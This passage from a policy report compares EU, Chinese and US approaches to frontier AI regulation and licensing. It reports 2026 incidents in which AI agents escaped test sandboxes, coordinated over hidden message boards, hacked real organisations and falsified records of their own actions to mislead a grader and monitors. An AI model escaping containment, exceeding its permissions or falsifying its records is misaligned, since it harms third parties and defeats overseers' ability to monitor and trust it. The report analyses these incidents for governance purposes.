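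The Code is stricter about outside evaluation than the Act, which does not require it. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They must also submit a first report on an incident within fixed deadlines.

| Serious incident | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
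|---|---|
| Major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A model's attack on another company's computers can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt, unlike under S.B. 53.

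When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still obey the law. Under Article 55, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, have the same duties as signatories such as Google, but must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

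### The Commission's new powers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office had to rely on developers' cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so;
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- impose fines, including for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

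The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that restricting a model would be reserved for extreme cases, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR has nearly this much access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. The Commission also picks the outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. This avoids the main fault of the old audit system in Gujarat, where factories chose their own auditors.

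In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This is a stronger power over release than any in the three American state laws, but it applies only to the European market, not to a developer's internal use of a model in San Francisco.

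The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The company in the earlier example could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test. If its turnover is $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The company would then lose money on average by skipping the test if the chance of that fine is more than one in six.

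Whether the chance is that high depends partly on staffing. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In November, Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 people into safety and security work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

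### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it detect breaches that companies do not report.

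The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

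On 9 October the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on loss of control. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists two other subjects: self-improving AI and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating a model.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings, each company will have at least 21 days to respond in writing. Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission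 had asked questions but had not publicly fined a developer of a general-purpose model or restricted a model.

### The exemption for research and testing

The investigations may depend on two provisions in Article 2 of the Act. The first exempts models and systems that companies develop and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text of both provisions.

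On a plain reading, the EU AI Act does not cover an accident during a test of an unreleased model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes this view of models in research or prototyping, and notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes them. A recital, a passage on the Act's purposes, explains that the Act should not undermine research and development. The developer must still obey other laws, such as those against hacking. The exemption also ends once the model is on the market, so it would not obviously protect a test of a model that customers can already use.

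Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments for applying the law earlier and treats the question as open. In the argument he finds more persuasive, a company builds a new model into an internal system, such as a coding agent with access to its computers, and puts that system into service when its staff begin to use it. Under another recital, a model inside such a system counts as being on the market, so on this argument the developer's duties begin before any public release.

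The same recital makes an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits this exception to models without systemic risk, so the most capable models would not qualify. The research exemption also doesn't clearly cover a commercial company's coding agent, because research is rarely the agent's sole purpose.

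Another gap is geographic, because the Act covers systems that people use in the EU or whose output they use there. Pistillo argues that it could cover a foreign developer that gives its European staff an internal system or shares the system's research results with them. A developer that kept a model and its results within the United States might not be covered until it released the model.

His argument applies better to a model that employees use for real work than to an agent being tested. While a company is still testing a system, it can reasonably claim that it has not put the system into service. The sentence about real-world conditions does not settle the question either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, whereas an agent that escapes from a simulated environment reaches the real world by accident.

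The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks that come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Including development would mean little if the duty began only at release. Its guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run. Stanciuc reports that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Virkkunen believes the present rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*.

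The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission would therefore risk losing a case against a company over an accident during a test. Its case would be stronger if it could show that the same weak precautions also applied to a model already on the market.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

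The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's other rules, which concern "high-risk" uses such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
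| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments did not roll back any rules already in force. The duties for general-purpose models therefore stayed in place, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers six days later as planned. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendments also expanded the AI Office's powers. Frontier developers got little relief, although models on the market before August 2025 already had until August 2027 to comply. That extra time matters less as companies replace their old models.

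### Approval before release in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers almost any chatbot for the general public. Officials review the application and can delay the launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, 238 of them that year.

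For the assessment, a 2024 technical document from a national standards committee requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The company must sample at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. It also samples at least 300 questions from a list of questions the model should refuse, and at least 300 from a list it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

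These requirements are much more definite than anything in the AI Act, but they cover different risks. The 31 risks include threats to state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and inaccurate answers. A model could pass without anyone testing whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon or tries to evade its developer's control.

Companies must also label what their models generate. Under rules in force since 1 September 2025, content that might mislead users must carry a label they can see or hear, and the file must contain hidden information about who produced it. Social media platforms must check for this information and warn their users. Labels may reduce deception by careless users, but a determined fraudster can remove them or use a foreign model.

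The Interim Measures do not apply to companies or research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption for work before public release is clearer than the EU's. Under it, DeepSeek could train a model and use it in its own research for months before the security assessment applied.

### Chinese guidance on frontier risks

Chinese officials have begun to address more extreme dangers, though mostly through guidance. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's direction, warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of it. It proposes grading risks by how a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it.

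An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, gives this work a stronger legal basis by calling for the state to monitor and assess AI risks and strengthen safety supervision. It does not specify how capable an AI system must be before its developer has to stop or add safeguards. The guidance also has not yet led to good safety frameworks, judging by the Future of Life Institute's low grades for Chinese developers.

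### The two systems on the five tests

| Test | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Does it require something new? | Risk assessments, incident reports and security, but the developer largely decides what risk is acceptable | Content tests with fixed pass marks, registration and labels |
| Which developers and stages does it cover? | Models on the EU market, with disputed coverage of internal deployment and testing | Services for the public in mainland China |
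| Can anyone detect a breach? | Yes, if the Commission uses its access or someone comes forward | Easily for public services, less so for internal work |
| What follows a breach? | Fines, or restrictions on the model | Refusal of registration, or suspension of the service |
| Does it survive competition? | Rivals in the EU market have the same duties | Rivals in the Chinese market have the same duties |

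China has enforced its rules more visibly than the European Union has. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the Chinese internet regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. Many were small products rather than new frontier models, so the number is better evidence of control over content than of control over AI development.

There is some evidence that China's approval system delays releases. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, when several rivals also received clearance. However, Baidu probably needed part of those five and a half months to improve the product, and the approval process was new.

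In Europe, the best-known delays came from other laws. Data protection concerns delayed the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, nearly four months after its American launch. Meta's assistant arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, following a dispute over the use of personal data. Like Baidu's wait, these delays postponed public access but did not stop the companies from developing better models.

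The AI Act has more visibly affected what developers document and report. For example, both risks that OpenAI added in its *Frontier Governance Framework* are on the Code's list. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen's first requests also made leading developers account for their cybersecurity and safety practices. These changes encourage companies to keep better records and assess a broader range of risks, and could lead to safer models if the AI Office challenges weak answers.

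## How the mechanisms handled the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four American developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. All four had published safety frameworks, California's S.B. 53 had been in force since January, and the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied for about a year. The break-ins therefore show how these mechanisms work when something goes wrong.

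### What happened

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The models ran as agents in closed environments, where each was supposed to work alone and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

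The attack grew out of a badly designed test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. Many agents kept trying to get a passing score by other means and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the automated grader worked. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the grader would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

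The Australian case came earlier, on 19 June. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but the Australian government said this included no personal information.

Anthropic's four cases happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. An internal research model broke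 into another company's application, but stopped once it concluded the target was real. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January.

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

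When developers test a model's hacking ability, they switch off some protections to see what it can do. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that they protected their released models better than their tests.

### Detection and notice

The table follows the OpenAI and Anthropic cases from discovery to consequence.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
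|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June | April or later | January |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, without knowing the source | OpenAI, by 12 August | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic, in August |
| When the developer told the victim | 20 July, after 9 days | 10 September, after 83 days | From 27 July, over three months after the earliest case at most | By 9 September, after at least six months |
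| When the public learned of the AI's role | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July | 9 September |
| When a government learned | Any report to California is confidential | 10 September by email; prime minister's office on 19 September | Any report to California is confidential | Any report to California is confidential |
| Rules that might apply | OpenAI's framework, S.B. 53, EU AI Act | No Australian duty to report AI incidents | Anthropic's framework, S.B. 53, EU AI Act | Anthropic's framework, S.B. 53, EU AI Act |
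| Main consequences so far | Pauses in testing and training, California lawsuit, EU questions | Apology, planned Australian regulator | Pauses in testing and some training, EU questions | Investigation by METR |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July did not discover theirs. These three organisations might never have learned what had happened if the developers had not searched their own logs.

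The Medicare case had the best-documented delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach, in a review of billions of agent runs, and another 29 days to report it. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The Australian government also lost time, as the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese initially dated the breach to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but the tabled documents put it a month earlier.

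On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks that the Hugging Face attack had revealed. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but the agency did not know this yet, and apparently OpenAI didn't either.

The 54 days OpenAI took to find the break-in are easier to excuse than the 29 days it then took to report it. Searching billions of records takes time, especially for behaviour that nobody expected. But once OpenAI had recorded a break-in at a government agency, it had little reason to wait, since it could have emailed the basic facts at once and sent the details later.

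### Warnings before the July attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and getting onto the internet when it should have been offline.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, but the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
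- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI found the next day that they had taken control of it, closed the routes it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. The company says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see its significance. It accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

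Staff correctly traced the June alarm to agents in a hacking test that were moving through the company's network, and they let the test continue. That makes the alarm hard to dismiss, even though such signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A company that runs huge numbers of agents will get many alarms, and most will turn out to be harmless.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that might have stopped the attack. They read agents' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of the company's internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI improved its methods after studying the incident. But the company could have extended its monitoring to these tests before July.

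### METR's investigation

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

They found that agents had worked out how to falsify records of their own actions to hide from the grader how they had found their answers. About 7% of the records examined contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The finding matters beyond this test because monitors and outside investigators rely on the same kind of record to find out what an agent has done.

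However, OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and excluded the incidents in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The team could therefore explain how the agents behaved but could not judge whether managers had ignored warnings, a question on which the public has only OpenAI's account.

Wijk and colleagues report that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

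Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the Anthropic cases. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic found the January case before the investigation began, while collecting records for METR.

Anthropic's changing explanation is another reason to want outside investigators. In July it described its first three cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was attacking a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 attack to make it clearer that the targets were real and ran the model again from that point. The model usually continued the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the cases partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning,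 in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It deserves credit for correcting itself, but readers of the July report could not have found the error.

### Which rules applied

None of the safety frameworks prevented the break-ins. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI announced only in August that a model might have reached its framework's Critical level, which triggers safeguards during development.

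S.B. 53 probably did not require reports of most of these cases, because nobody was hurt. The falsified records at OpenAI come closer to a reportable incident, because the agents hid their actions during a test designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, or that the model was above the law's compute threshold.

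The EU's rules might cover the break-ins, depending on how courts interpret the exemption for research and testing. The Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face and most of the other known cases had happened.

If all the rules had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded it, the company would have had to report it within 72 hours under New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, within 5 days under the EU's Code of Practice if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 15 days under California's law. It took 29 days. But those reports go to officials in New York, Brussels and California, so OpenAI could have met every deadline without informing Services Australia.

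Private warnings through the Frontier Model Forum do not seem to have helped much either. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. If OpenAI had told its rivals about the May escapes when staff first saw them, Anthropic might have searched its own records two months earlier.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company briefly stopped its internal hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. No law or pledge required these pauses. They delayed training as well as release, but outsiders cannot tell how much they delayed any new capability.

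The companies also made their tests safer. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. That rule might have changed the response to the June alarm. Anthropic has asked outside testers to seal off their environments, tell models explicitly what they must not attack, and check that each task has a solution.

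OpenAI's framework may account for some of the new monitoring. The company imposed the strictest requirements on models like Astra, which may be at the Critical level. Most of the other changes resulted from the incidents, the publicity and probably the fear of legal trouble. OpenAI would have needed to repair its systems anyway, because the agents had attacked them too.

Some evidence suggests that later models behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But both newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test is weak evidence of what they would do to a real target. A rate of 30% is also far too high for a system that might be connected to the internet by mistake.

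Better monitors will not catch everything. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour in its cases, but another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack. That monitor classified the targets as simulated because of the model's written reasoning.

Disclosure has become more regular. In September OpenAI introduced a procedure for investigating and publishing cases in which its models act without authorisation. By 16 October, Fortune reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June. Anthropic says it is setting up a similar process with criteria for what it reports and when. Both companies can still change their procedures.

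Governments have mostly responded with questions, lawsuits and plans. The White House accord includes a promise to ensure that models do not hack other systems, California has sued OpenAI, and the European Commission is examining OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its questions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks. The Australian government has also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider mandatory reporting. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not create a reporting duty or set a start date.

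### How much voluntary disclosure achieved

The public knows about most of these cases because companies published them, which is a fair argument for self-regulation. Anthropic's first three cases are the best evidence for it. The company searched its records without a legal order, found break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, and told the public within a week of finding them.

OpenAI deserves less credit for disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, because it probably could not have kept that role secret for long. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and its own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did act quickly once it realized it was involved.

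The Medicare case shows how badly voluntary disclosure can work. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. OpenAI has apologised and told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The 83-day delay did little damage because the data was not very sensitive, but it could have been disastrous if the agent had left behind a way into a hospital's systems.

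Disclosure also depends on a company looking for problems. A company that searched less would have less to disclose and would look safer. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who checked a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and even a 10% sample would more likely than not have missed them all. The first review missed the January case, and Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records.

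Oversight therefore failed to prevent the break-ins, but voluntary disclosure helped people learn about them, sometimes very late. Such disclosure may decline, because OpenAI, which published more cases than it had to, now faces a lawsuit that relies partly on its admissions. The suit may well be justified, but other companies could conclude that it is safer to search their records less carefully. As long as searching and reporting remain largely voluntary, the most open companies will face most of the legal and political consequences.

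## Proposals for mandatory testing and licensing

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to agents moving through the company's network and decided for themselves that the hacking test could continue. Several proposals would give some of these decisions to an outside authority. A developer would have to satisfy that authority before releasing a model, and in some versions before training it, much as an aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of plane.

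### From registration to licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) was an early proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It had three parts. Experts from inside and outside the industry would write safety standards. Developers would register with the government and report on their models, so that regulators knew what was being developed. A public authority would enforce the standards by punishing breaches or issuing licences.

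Licensing requires developers to get a regulator's approval before they proceed, whereas a regulator that can only punish breaches has to act afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues saw good reasons to check models early, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and fining a developer does not recover copies of a model whose weights are already public. They also worried that licensing could reduce competition, and considered it only for the riskiest models.

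In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if necessary. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their plans kept the risks acceptable.

The burden of proof matters most when test results are unclear, as they were when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help with biological weapons. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can release it without extra protections, whereas a developer that has to prove its model is safe must add protections or wait. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4, though no law required it to.

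### How a safety case works

Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to meet this burden with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required one for each offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the safety case and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

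For a hacking test like OpenAI's, the main claim might be that the agents will not affect any computer outside the test. The developer would break this into smaller claims and support each one with evidence:

1. The agents cannot reach the internet. Specialists have spent a week trying to get out of the test environment.
2. If an agent does get out, a monitor will notice. Staff have staged escapes and counted how many the monitor caught.
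3. Staff will stop the test in time. They have practised this, including at night.

If agents escape in one test out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape in ten, one test in 1,000 leads to an unnoticed escape. This calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of such escapes, the figure rises to one test in 200. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions, so a regulator should closely question the assumption that the failures are unrelated.

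*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. The third is hard to support with tests if a model can tell that it is being tested.

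A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A safety case is therefore useful only if the authority has the expertise to find its weak points and the power to reject it.

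### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He had previously supported laws requiring companies only to disclose their practices, because nobody knew exactly what the dangers would look like. He now thought this reason no longer held, given the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

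Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release.

The details are in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same day. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to:

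- publish a risk report at least every six months, which would also cover any internal model substantially riskier than those the public can use;
- give an independent evaluator the unredacted report and access to their most capable models, and let the evaluator publish a critical review;
- protect their weights and training systems from outsiders and their own staff, and pay experts to try to break in;
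- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days.

Anthropic's proposed definition of an incident is slightly broader than California's, because the theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was harmed. But a loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury. Under this definition, a company might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which happened a month after the proposal was written.

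Anthropic's proposal is also looser than aircraft certification, because it would have companies engage evaluators "regularly" but does not expressly require an evaluator to finish its review before each release. Suppose a company publishes a risk report in January and releases a much more capable model in March. The evaluator might not examine the company's full case for that model until the July report. The regulator could then fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict the model already in use.

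Anthropic offers several ways to prevent the regulator from abusing its power. Under one option, the regulator could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It could not block a model that the company and its evaluator both considered safe, even if the regulator's own experts disagreed.

In June 2026, the government abruptly restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes these restrictions as a de facto licensing scheme. They are a good reason to limit the regulator's discretion. But a regulator with no discretion depends entirely on the evaluator, so the choice of evaluator becomes crucial.

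In October Anthropic took a draft bill to members of Congress. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill "a bad joke", and the requirement that a risk be imminent would be very hard to meet. An evaluator might show that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but not that anyone was about to do so. The grounds Politico lists also leave out automated research, one of the four risks in the June proposal.

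*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Amodei was suggesting that the government should be able to block training as well as releases.

### What the other companies want

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law eight days before Anthropic released its framework. OpenAI wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. The tests would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

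OpenAI would add yearly audits and a ban on the use of untested frontier models on federal government systems. That ban might influence developers more than the findings would, because those with untested models would lose government customers. OpenAI's position has softened since 2023, when it called for governments to license the most powerful models.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' policy statements. The table combines its findings with the two June proposals.

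| Company | Outside check on models | Can the authority stop a release? | Audits of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators or a government agency | Yes | Independent review of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | CAISI tests the most capable models | No | Yearly |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | No general power to block | Yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
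| Microsoft (2023) | Licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence | Outside testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | None required, but companies would share partly trained models with the government | No | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's position is the closest to full licensing, but it is also the oldest and dates from a time when licensing had more political support. One advantage of Meta's position is that government experts who see a model during training can point out problems while they are still easy to fix, although Meta would not have to act on their advice.

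Meta rejects review before release, arguing that delaying a model "even by a month" could end America's lead. But last summer the best American model was a little over four months ahead of the best Chinese one, so a one-month review of every American model would have left a lead of about three months.

The leading companies' positions have moved closer together since June. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that by mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted independent tests before release and a body that could restrict access to dangerous models. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders argued that laboratories should prove their safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. That would put the burden of proof on developers, as Bengio and colleagues wanted, but OpenAI has not said which authority would judge the proof.

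### Regulatory markets

Amodei's alternative to a government tester comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that private regulators compete for developers' business under government supervision. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a catastrophe.
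2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods would achieve this outcome.
3. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that perform badly.

The government would need to know only whether the private regulators were getting results, not how best to test a model. These regulators could also pay AI experts competitive salaries, and would profit if they invented a cheaper or faster test.

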